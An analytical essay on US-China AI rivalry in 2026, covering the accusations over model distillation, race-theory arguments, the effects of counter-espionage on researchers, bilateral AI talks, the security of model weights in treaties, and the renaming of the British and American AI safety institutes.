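In the dispute over distillation, both governments appear to have taken a milder tone in private than in public. At meetings in Chengdu in July 2026, American commerce officials privately told Chinese regulators that some copying might amount to theft of intellectual property. The regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against real theft, but made no firm commitments, according to Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026),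 which carries a Reuters investigation. On 8 September three American security agencies made the accusation in public. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry called it groundless the next day and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

The ministry objected both to the statement and to security agencies issuing it. According to Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, the ministry said that by using these agencies, the United States was "binding the interests of individual companies and capital to national security". Critics of the security frame make much the same complaint.

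The comparison is flawed, however, because the threat of sanctions explains the ministry's anger at least as well as the security language does. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions over distillation on 23 July, and by 27 July Chinese state media were carrying a warning in reply (China Daily, *US warned over AI sanctions threat*, 2026). The ministry also made its countermeasures conditional on American action against Chinese companies, which supports this explanation. In the same statement, it offered talks (The Business Times, *China ‘willing’ to hold AI talks with US despite row over models*, 2026).

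Five weeks later, Beijing proposed export controls on its own AI. The draft would restrict companies from transferring abroad the weights and source code of some of the most capable models, including those that have at least two trillion parameters and were trained on sensitive data, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Companies had to start registering such exports immediately, before the rules were final, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). China was moving to treat weights as a strategic good after the Trump administration had dropped US controls on them.

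The evidence favours motives for the draft other than retaliation, though it might still be one of the promised countermeasures. The draft exempts open-source technology that is already public, and it covers solar and biomedical technologies, in which China has a growing edge. The ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse by non-state groups and keep AI under human control. The threshold depends on a model's size and ranking, which is also what one would expect if the state was getting involved because of growing capability rather than American rhetoric.

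Relations between the two leaders did not worsen in step with the accusations. In September Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel. On 16 November Washington restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Three days later the two presidents held hands and briefly hugged in Shenzhen, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports. Warm summits can hide fear and official protests can exaggerate it, but the record of 2026 gives little sign that talk of stolen models made the rivalry much worse, and sanctions and chip rules drew sharper responses.

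### The hawks' reply

Hawks, who want the United States to win the race and guard its lead, can fairly answer much of the criticism by pointing out that the rivalry is older than the security frame. In 2017 China's government announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh conceded that the race rhetoric of the time reflected real shifts in strategy. On this view, enmity (e) was already high when people began to campaign for protecting model weights, and better security has almost no downside.

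*Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the hawks' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. The paper replies that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. The strength of this reply depends on how responsive the opponent is. Suppose a country gets 4 points for racing while its rival holds back, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 1 for holding back alone. If China ignores what America does, America always does one point better by racing. If China holds back 80 percent of the time when America does and 20 percent of the time when America races, America averages 2.6 points by holding back and 2.4 by racing.

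With these payoffs, American restraint is the better choice only if it raises the chance of Chinese restraint by more than 50 percentage points. That is a large effect to expect when China can't easily check whether the restraint is real. Different payoffs would change the threshold, but the real disagreement between hawks and doves is over a threshold of this kind.

The history of the atomic bomb gives the hawks some support. Work on the hydrogen bomb went slowly while the United States had a monopoly, and Truman ordered it to go ahead only after the Soviet atomic test, which Fuchs's spying had brought forward. Tighter security might have delayed both the Soviet bomb and the American response to it. But during its monopoly the United States showed restraint only on the hydrogen bomb. Its stockpile of ordinary atomic bombs grew from about ten in 1946 to well over a hundred in 1949.

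### What America did with its lead in 2026

The hawks' argument can satisfy people who care mainly about safety only if whoever holds the lead uses it to be cautious. The companies did some of this in 2026, when Anthropic kept its first Mythos model from the public and OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the White House's request.

These cases fit the theory less well than they seem to. Chinese developers made significant progress in closing the gap that summer, according to The Straits Times, so the labs were being careful while their lead was shrinking. They gave misuse as the reason, and what the models could do to computer systems seems to explain their caution better than the size of their lead over the nearest Chinese competitor. The labs were also slow to use their lead to improve security. If press reports about their defences are right, the companies that complained loudest about Chinese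 copying had not accepted the delays that stronger protection would bring.

Officials treated the American lead in AI as a reason not to slow down. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen he called the United States the world leader in "superintelligence", his administration's name for AI, and said it opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology, but added that "we have to be careful".

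If a country must hurry whether it is behind or ahead, no lead is large enough to justify caution. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who reason this way could come to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival.

The June directive is a partial exception, since it took two leading models offline for 18 days. But it restricted foreigners' access to finished models and did nothing to slow the development of the next ones.

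A hawk can fairly object that none of this tests a secure lead, because the labs never had one. The November chip rule may give them something closer to one. Zhipu's next flagship model, planned for November, could slip into 2027, and Moonshot might need more than a year between major releases, instead of about six months, if it lost all its overseas computing power, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). If the delays happen, American labs will have some extra months over those two companies in 2027, which they could use for testing and security or to release the next model sooner.

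## Cooperation with China and other countries

Governments could try to agree on caution instead of leaving it to whichever lab is ahead. Critics expect the security frame to prevent this, because officials who see China mainly as a thief will not want their safety researchers working with Chinese ones. How right the critics are depends on the kind of cooperation, since some kinds reveal almost nothing worth stealing.

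### Where rivals could work together

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) assesses four areas of technical work. Verification means checking claims about an AI system or its hardware, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. Protocols are written rules and best practices, such as what to do when a model crosses a danger threshold. Infrastructure covers shared tools, from testing software to a jointly run computing centre. Evaluations measure what a model can do and how safe it is.

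In each area, joint work could go wrong in several ways. It might push AI capabilities forward everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give the rival an opening to do damage, for example by planting a backdoor in shared software. Bucknall and colleagues rate these risks as follows:

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
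|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols are best suited to cooperation because they mostly record what everyone already knows, although governments sometimes bend international standards to suit their own companies. Verification is also well suited because the two sides can limit checks to facts they have agreed to reveal. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let others fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Cooperating on evaluations is harder because finding the worst a model can do requires drawing out its best performance, and the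 same techniques improve the model. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" is useful in testing, and some developers now build the instruction into their products.

The ratings are expert judgments, and the paper leaves the benefits of cooperation for later work. An area may look safe partly because little happens in it. For example, two governments could agree on what counts as an AI incident without either changing how its companies build models.

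Strict lab security would affect the four areas unevenly. It would barely affect protocols. It would obstruct on-site verification, because an isolated data centre with vetted staff could not easily admit Chinese inspectors, who might learn what hardware it contains and how its defences work. The two sides could still develop verification methods openly, so that outsiders could check them for backdoors. Shared testing software would survive, but a joint computing centre could not use any leading lab's weights. Joint tests of unreleased models would end first. The security framing would cause only part of that loss, because few governments would give a rival their best hacking model for testing even without it.

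Most scientific cooperation between the United States and China does not go through governments. American and Chinese researchers work together more than those of any other two countries. In AI safety, China has been the United States' most frequent foreign partner since 2017, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Guarding model weights does not interfere with this work, but treating the researchers with suspicion can.

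### What counter-espionage did to scientists

The United States has already run a campaign against Chinese spying in research. The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in 2018 to stop economic espionage, but it mostly pursued academics of Chinese origin for failing to disclose ties to Chinese institutions in federal grant applications. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2023) reports that it openly investigated about 150 of them and charged about two dozen. In January 2021 federal agents arrested Gang Chen, a former head of mechanical engineering at MIT. His laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. Prosecutors dropped all charges a year after his arrest.

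Thorp (2022), editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, wrote in *The China Initiative must end* that the campaign had produced little if any evidence of trade secrets reaching China. According to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*, the US Justice Department formally ended the initiative in February 2022 while broadening its strategy against threats from foreign states.

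Between December 2021 and March 2022, Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities. They found that 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 65 percent worried about collaborating with China, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for them. Yet 89 percent of all respondents wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

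These percentages are probably too high for the whole population. The sample was not random, people with a grievance are more likely to answer, and the survey was done for an advocacy group founded in response to Chen's arrest. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the likely biases exaggerate the harm, though two similar surveys gave consistent results. The government was also not the only source of fear. When asked why they felt unsafe, 67 percent pointed to investigations of Chinese-origin researchers and 65 percent to anti-Asian hate and violence.

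Considering leaving also doesn't mean a scientist will leave. Xie and colleagues tracked the institutional addresses on more than 2.3 million papers to find scientists who had moved back to China. The number of junior scientists returning each year was four to five times its 2005–2010 level by 2018, and five to six times that level in most fields by 2021. The rise began well before the China Initiative, when Chinese universities were already offering money and prestige. The returnees remain a very small share of Chinese-origin scientists in America.

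*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024), also published in PNAS, measured scientists' output rather than their feelings. In August 2018 the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, wrote to universities about undisclosed foreign funding. By July 2021 the agency had investigated at least 214 scientists, and 90 percent of the cases involved China.

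Jia and colleagues compared 35,140 American life scientists who had published with co-authors in China between 2010 and 2014 to 78,086 who had published only with co-authors in other foreign countries. They used difference-in-differences, subtracting the change in the comparison group's output after 2018 from the change in the China group's. The result is the effect of the investigations if the two groups' output would otherwise have moved in parallel.

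Relative to the comparison group, the scientists with Chinese partners published about 2 percent fewer papers in PubMed, the main medical index, and citations of their PubMed papers fell by about 10 percent. The gap opened in 2019, before the pandemic. It was no larger at universities with publicly known cases, and the agency had investigated only about one scientist for every 164 in the China group, so direct punishment cannot explain most of it. Several of the 12 scientists interviewed described dropping Chinese partners and switching topics because any paperwork mistake might bring scrutiny.

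The study cannot tell whether papers were cited less because they were weaker or because researchers were reluctant to cite people with Chinese ties. Chinese pandemic restrictions could account for some of the later decline, but the effect was larger in fields that depended more on NIH money or on work with China, which points to the investigations as a cause. Scientific output also grew more slowly in the harder-hit fields in both countries, apparently more so in China. Even a hawk who would welcome that result in missile research has less reason to welcome it in the life sciences. NIH director Monica Bertagnolli later acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian researchers, according to *Pandora's Box*.

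### From universities to AI labs

Many people at AI labs might react the same way. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38 percent of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degrees in China, slightly more than had earned them in the United States. In the survey by Xie and colleagues, engineering and computer science faculty were among those most afraid to do research.

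The cause of the fear applies less to AI companies. Of the 445 respondents who wanted to avoid federal grants, 84 percent feared legal liability for mistakes in forms and disclosures. An engineer at OpenAI does not file grant applications and seldom depends on a laboratory in Shanghai. A company can also log every employee's access to the weights without singling anyone out, and it can pay people enough to accept the inconvenience. The NIH result is therefore a poor guide to the harm ordinary lab security would do.

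Securitization can lead the state to sort researchers by nationality. The June 2026 directive against Anthropic did this when it barred the company's foreign employees from its models. Requiring security clearances would make the sorting permanent, since the government rarely grants them to non-citizens.

Rhetoric alone may also drive people away. In October 2025 Yao Shunyu, a physicist who had left Anthropic for Google DeepMind, wrote that his objection to Anthropic's "anti-China statements" accounted for about 40 percent of his decision. One resignation is weak evidence, he gave more weight to other reasons, and he moved to another American-owned company. But Anthropic still lost a researcher, and whatever know-how he had, to a competitor.

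The United States loses more when a departing researcher goes to China. Song-Chun Zhu, a prominent computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, returned there and became dean of an AI institute at Peking University. A widely shared article on Chinese social media thanked Trump for sending such people home, but that does not show why Zhu left. The case of the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen is clearer. American officials accused him of communist sympathies in 1950 and revoked his clearance. They let him go to China in 1955, and he later led its missile programme.

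So far few of the best AI researchers seem to have followed Qian. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that 87 of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one. They had stayed through the China Initiative and the first chip controls. The study could not include students who never came, and in the survey 86 percent of faculty thought recruiting top international students had become harder than it was five years earlier.

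### The talks of autumn 2026

Accusations of theft did not shut down diplomacy between the United States and China in September 2026. On 8 September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. The two governments still held their first dialogue on AI that month, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue.

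On 25 September, 17 days after the accusation, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Chinese government confirmed both the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which match almost word for word, though one calls the technology "super intelligence" and the other AI.

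In a November speech, Bessent said either side would be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, reported that officials had set the next round for 27 November.

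Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip rules. Xi called for the two countries to jointly guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, Global Times reported. The next day Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would go well beyond President Biden's November 2024 understanding with Xi, which concerned only nuclear weapons.

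The US-China agreement on human control of military AI may have little effect. It does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. Without those details, a commander who approves a list of 200 targets in a minute could arguably count as "involved".

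Still, this record contradicts the strong form of the critics' prediction, that treating China as a thief makes cooperation impossible. Bessent announced the military agreement in the same interview in which he said that American labs needed to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He also said that the presidents had not discussed the spying allegations involving Nvidia's former chief executive.

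A weaker prediction fits the record better. Nearly everything the governments have agreed to is among the protocols that Bucknall and colleagues rate as least risky: exchanging views, warning of incidents, and stating a principle. Neither side has accepted inspectors or a limit on what it builds. The exchange on testing will be more informative, because the American test of hacking ability is classified and officials will have to decide how much of their method they can share. However, three months is a short time for a negotiation. Washington and Moscow took much longer to reach their first arms treaties, and no one attributed that delay to a campaign about theft.

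The talks also depend on things that have little to do with espionage, such as both presidents' desire for calm. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* quotes an economist who described Trump as "Xi's best option" for stopping further chip controls. A president who disliked Xi might have used the same distillation advisory as a reason to cancel the talks.

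Because the AI dialogue is part of the trade negotiations, the Treasury leads it rather than the agencies that wrote the advisory. That may have protected it in September. But being part of the trade negotiations also ties the dialogue to a truce that expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times. China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures over the November chip rules, so the talks are more likely to end over hardware than over stolen models.

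### Allies after the June cut-off

The June directive also applied to American allies, though they had done nothing to provoke it. Read literally, it covered even the British government's testers, who had examined OpenAI's o1 jointly with their American counterparts in 2024. Cooperation on evaluations is closest among allies, and an order that sorts people by citizenship would end it.

RUSI expects such restrictions to increase demand for "AI sovereignty", meaning AI that a country can build or run without depending on foreign companies. The European Commission has announced a technological sovereignty package that includes European AI tools and a law to expand computing infrastructure. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK plans to design the country's first "fully sovereign" frontier model. European leaders met Trump, Amodei and the heads of other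 labs at the G7 summit in France that month but did not discuss the directive.

This movement began before the directive. The Latin American model Latam-GPT dates from February, and European officials have complained about dependence on American cloud companies for years. The directive showed that the US government could switch off a leading model overnight, which made a hypothetical worry a practical concern in procurement.

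Countries that cannot afford a frontier model may turn to open-weight ones, and many of the best of those are Chinese. Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America, according to RUSI. A measure that Washington justified by citing the threat from foreign military intelligence could therefore widen the market for Chinese AI. If the sovereignty movement succeeds, there would also be more frontier developers to bring into any safety agreement and more sets of weights to steal. The cost may keep most of these projects from ever reaching the frontier.

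Better protection of model weights, by contrast, would not have offended any ally. An American lab could store its weights in a highly secure facility and still sell French customers access to its models. Allies would have reason to object if the government also restricted who could use the models, for example by reserving the best ones for Americans with security clearances.

### Treaties and stolen weights

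An agreement on AI may need lab security. In July 2026 an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* asked for an international effort. Suppose governments took up the idea and agreed to limit how large a model anyone may train. Because training takes enormous computing power, inspectors could enforce the limit by counting specialized chips and measuring how long they run.

Inspectors who would notice a model being trained might easily miss a stolen copy in use, because running a model takes much less computing power than training it. If a treaty let a few supervised labs build stronger models than everyone else, a country outside the treaty could wait and steal one. Knowing this, each member would have less reason to accept a limit on its own work.

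Theft also makes restraint harder to sustain in the race model, because it shrinks the leader's lead and leaves less room for caution. A treaty is meant to produce the same caution without requiring anyone to be ahead, but its members still have to believe that cheating isn't worthwhile, and poor security makes cheating easier.

Too much secrecy can also undermine a treaty, since outsiders cannot tell whether the owner of a sealed data centre is complying. The Cold War superpowers partly solved this problem. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's nuclear test sites without either country having to reveal how its bombs worked. The experiment helped to settle how to verify a treaty limiting the size of underground tests, which both sides had signed in 1974 but not ratified.

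Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could cooperate on securing model weights. The rivals could design encryption methods for very large files, agree on specifications for tamper-resistant hardware, and work out how an outsider can confirm that a lab is well protected without seeing the weights. Countries already share standards for cryptographic equipment through international bodies while keeping their own systems secret. The work would have to be limited to general standards to avoid revealing weaknesses in anyone's existing defences.

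Nuclear history gives the idea some support. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from setting off a weapon without authorization. They were simple enough to explain without giving away weapon secrets, and an accidental explosion would have endangered both countries. A 1980 convention, since extended, obliges the United States, China, Russia and many others to protect civilian nuclear material from theft.

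Both governments now say they worry about AI weapons in the hands of non-state groups, and the Chinese draft rules of October 2026 would restrict the export of some weights partly for that reason. An argument for lab security based on the threat from terrorists and criminals could therefore appeal to Beijing, while one based on Chinese spies could not. This is the clearest case where the choice of words might change what cooperation is possible.

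The comparison with nuclear locks is weaker in one respect, because each side may want to steal the model weights it would be helping the other to protect. Washington gained nothing from a Soviet bomb that a rogue officer could set off, but the NSA might gain a great deal from a Chinese lab that left its weights exposed, and Chinese intelligence has the same interest in American labs. Joint standards would therefore be easier to agree on for protection against criminals, roughly RAND's third security level, than for defences against states.

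## The safety community's neutrality and its critics

Washington and Beijing could more easily agree on joint standards for protecting model weights if experts they both trusted wrote the drafts. Scientists have done such work before. From 1957, American and Soviet physicists met privately at the Pugwash conferences and discussed how to verify arms limits, even when their governments were hardly talking. The Soviet participants needed official approval to attend, so the meetings were never fully independent, but negotiators on both sides used ideas from them.

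For the safety community, neutrality would mean not serving any one state, company or party. A neutral researcher can still call a Chinese model dangerous, as long as she would say the same about an American model given the same evidence.

### What neutrality is worth

Suppose a safety test flags 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless ones. A foreign official who initially thinks a model is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless should be 90 percent confident that it is dangerous after a warning. Now suppose the official thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the tester would condemn any model from a rival country, whatever the results. The official would then expect a dangerous model to get a warning 94 percent of the time and a harmless one 46 percent of the time, so a warning should make the official only 67 percent confident. Even if the tester is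 honest, this suspicion cuts the increase in the official's confidence by more than half.

A reputation for neutrality helps safety researchers get rival governments to cooperate. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report, and some thirty countries, including China, named advisers for its 2025 edition. A laboratory that belonged to one country's defence ministry would have been very unlikely to get advisers from all of them.

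The AI safety community had given up some of its neutrality long before anyone campaigned about stolen model weights. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and many safety researchers work for the labs whose models they judge. The Biden administration founded the American safety institute, so Republicans could regard it as a Democratic project. Advocates adopted the security frame partly to counter this partisan image, since both parties want to keep secrets from China, but the frame commits them to siding with the United States against China.

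### How the security frame could spend it

Defence ministries and intelligence agencies pay for research, and a safety group that warns them about Chinese spies is in a good position to apply for that money. Its staff could become less neutral without falsifying anything. They would study what the client cares about, such as whether a model helps people make nerve agents, and neglect questions it would rather avoid, such as whether its own targeting software is reliable. Researchers who hope to work for an agency also hesitate to criticize it. This argument is based more on how patronage works in other fields than on any known case in AI safety.

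Evaluators face a more specific pressure over security clearances. In November 2026 Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic representative, was promoting a bill that would require the NSA to review powerful models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports him saying that outside testing organizations can help developers but lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews. An outside group that got clearances would learn more about the models, but it could no longer publish everything it learned and might have to keep its foreign staff away from the work.

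Alliances with China hawks are easier to document. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career-advice group 80,000 Hours and wants AI development to slow down, supports tighter controls on chip exports to China. He thinks they would strengthen America's position in any negotiations over an AI treaty. Many hawks support the same controls so that America can win without a treaty. The alliance will last only until someone proposes the treaty, and by then the hawks will already have the controls. An advocate who has spent years defending America's lead will also find it hard to argue for giving up a little of it for safety.

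A reader of an essay by Leicht pointed out that something similar happened to the scientists who campaigned against nuclear testing in the 1950s. They found that officials would listen only if they accepted the nuclear deterrent, so they stopped questioning it and argued as technical experts. Edward Teller, a physicist with equally good credentials, then disputed whether a ban was feasible or worth having. Because the campaigners had based their case on expertise, the disagreement weakened both the ban and their reputation for objectivity. They still got a treaty in 1963 that stopped American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere but left underground testing legal. Nobody can know whether they could have achieved more by continuing to question the deterrent.

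### Britain drops "Safety"

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the country's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He said the name was changing because of the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not "focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. It would set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office and work with the defence ministry's science laboratory and the national security community.

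Kyle's examples all concerned people who might use AI to do harm, and he said nothing about guarding AI companies against spies. The renaming was therefore part of a broader turn towards security language, and the campaign about stolen weights is not much to blame for it.

Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. The institute had been testing whether models could help with weapons and hacking. But at its founding it had also listed societal impacts among its priorities, and TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* described the new name as a sign that its scope had narrowed to exclude misinformation and effects on society. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected to the removal of bias from the institute's scope.

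Some press reports exaggerated the change. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* reported that the institute would stop focusing on "the risks of AI" as well as on bias and free speech. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee on 24 February that other programmes in his department would deal with bias. He also cited Bengio's report to warn that risks might come from the models themselves, with no malicious person behind them. Such risks are the safety community's main worry, and the institute kept working on them. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

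The announcement also raised a question about neutrality towards companies. In the same press release, Kyle announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services, and the release quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on working with the institute. Britain was therefore arranging to use Anthropic's products while its institute tested Anthropic's models. A different unit of the government made the agreement, and there is no sign that it affected any test, but a competitor could reasonably ask whether it did.

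### The American center changes its name twice

*Wired* reported in March 2025 that the government had told the U.S. AI Safety Institute's research partners to stop working on "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" and to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025).

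Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", then promised that the center would keep commercial AI secure to the government's national security standards. The next day, Paulo Carvao (2025) of the Harvard Kennedy School called this language somewhat contradictory. A month later, he argued that the new name marked a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie, whose group Americans for Responsible Innovation campaigns for AI safeguards, instead welcomed the survival of the institute's core mission and credited it to support from both parties.

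The U.S. Department of Commerce's published list of tasks supports both of them. The center would still test models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, through voluntary agreements with developers. It would also compare American systems with those of "adversaries", look for backdoors in foreign models, and work with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Abroad it would resist "burdensome" regulation of American technology and help to ensure American dominance of international AI standards. Lutnick did not intend the center to be neutral between states, and the task of ensuring American dominance prevents it from being so.

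The consequences appeared in September 2025, when the center published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. It found that they performed worse than American models and were far easier for attackers to hijack. Lutnick used the evaluation to argue that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The measurements may well be right, and researchers can rerun many of the tests on DeepSeek's published weights. But an official in Jakarta or Brasília who is choosing a model and has read the center's list of tasks has good reason to discount the result, as in the 40 percent example.

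In September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The US center for AI safety became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. By November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. A director hired in April lost the job within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Critics feared the administration might mute the center's findings to please the technology industry, while others thought closeness to the president could bring it more attention and money.

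Trump had meanwhile put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. One of its other leaders is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memo against Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

The security frame isn't to blame for most of this. Presidents can sideline an agency under any name, and the fear that officials will protect American companies from bad test results has little to do with Chinese spies. The center's history is better evidence against the hope that security language brings resources. After two new names that stress standards, innovation and American power, it has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by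 the Republican Jay Obernolte to put the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Putting the center into law would do more for its independence than renaming it.

### Scholars of present harms

AI ethics scholars study what automated systems already do to people, such as ranking job applicants or tracking warehouse workers. They were criticizing the safety community before the alarm over espionage began. When thousands of people signed an open letter in March 2023 asking labs to pause the training of the largest models, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that the letter focused on imaginary future minds and ignored harms that companies were already causing.

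In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, develops the charge into an account of power. He argues that executives who warn of extinction present themselves as the only people fit to prevent it, which justifies large investments and light regulation, and that governments follow their lead. He concedes that President Biden's 2023 executive order mentioned civil rights and labour, but notes that its firmest duties applied to developers of very large models. He adds that talk of a race with China makes haste look patriotic, and that national security becomes "another trump card against democratic deliberation".

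His examples show where officials placed their strictest rules, but not that those rules took anything away from other problems. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether the public makes such a trade-off in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reading about catastrophic risks made participants worry more about catastrophe and no less about present harms. Voters can apparently hold both concerns at once, but an agency with a fixed budget and a written remit has less room to address both.

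When the British government renamed its institute, it made the choice that ethics scholars had feared, though it did not simply put future harms ahead of present ones. The institute kept its work on harms committed by criminals and hostile states, and it gained a team to work on fraud and child abuse images, which are present harms. Work on bias went elsewhere. The party responsible for a biased AI system is usually an employer, a company or a public office. Security language implies an attacker from outside, so it is poorly suited to describing harm that a government or its favoured companies do to citizens.

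The security frame makes this quarrel worse because it presents the AI company as the potential victim, while ethics scholars want that company to answer for its conduct. People who warn of human extinction at least count warehouse workers among those to protect.

### Open-source developers

Developers who publish or build on open-weight models suspect a commercial motive, and they too made this accusation before the recent campaign about theft. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of spreading fear of catastrophe to get rules that would shut out open competitors.

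Aaron Day, who builds software with both open and closed models, argues in a 2026 essay for the Brownstone Institute, a libertarian think tank, that closed labs need customers who rent and Washington wants to be able to turn models off, while a person who owns a copy of a model needs neither. He concludes that "There is no China versus the US", only an effort to use patriotism against open models. By his account, 25 companies and groups signed a July 2026 letter asking Washington not to crack down on open weights, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not.

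Day's larger theory does not hold up well. He regards the fall of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and a supporter of open models, as a coup. But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Huang resigned after admitting an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, and that Trump personally lobbied Nvidia's board to take him back. Trump would probably not have done this if his government had been trying to remove Huang.

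The narrower suspicion that commercial interests influence the labs' security claims is more reasonable. The Chinese companies that American labs accuse of distillation are also among the main publishers of open-weight models, and they compete with those labs on price. Sanctions over distillation would both punish copying and remove a competitor. Jon Lindsay, a security scholar at Georgia Tech, makes a related point in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025). He observes that the firms that would profit from very capable AI also ask for safety rules that would burden newcomers, and that defence contractors gain by raising the prospect of a Chinese victory. He calls this securitization, but unlike the Copenhagen School, he uses the term to mean exaggerating a threat for gain.

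Lindsay's own comparison with cyber policy supports the concern about theft. He says threat-mongers in that field talked up catastrophic warfare and neglected espionage, which was duller and far more common. If AI follows the same pattern, hype will tend to hide the danger of stolen model files.

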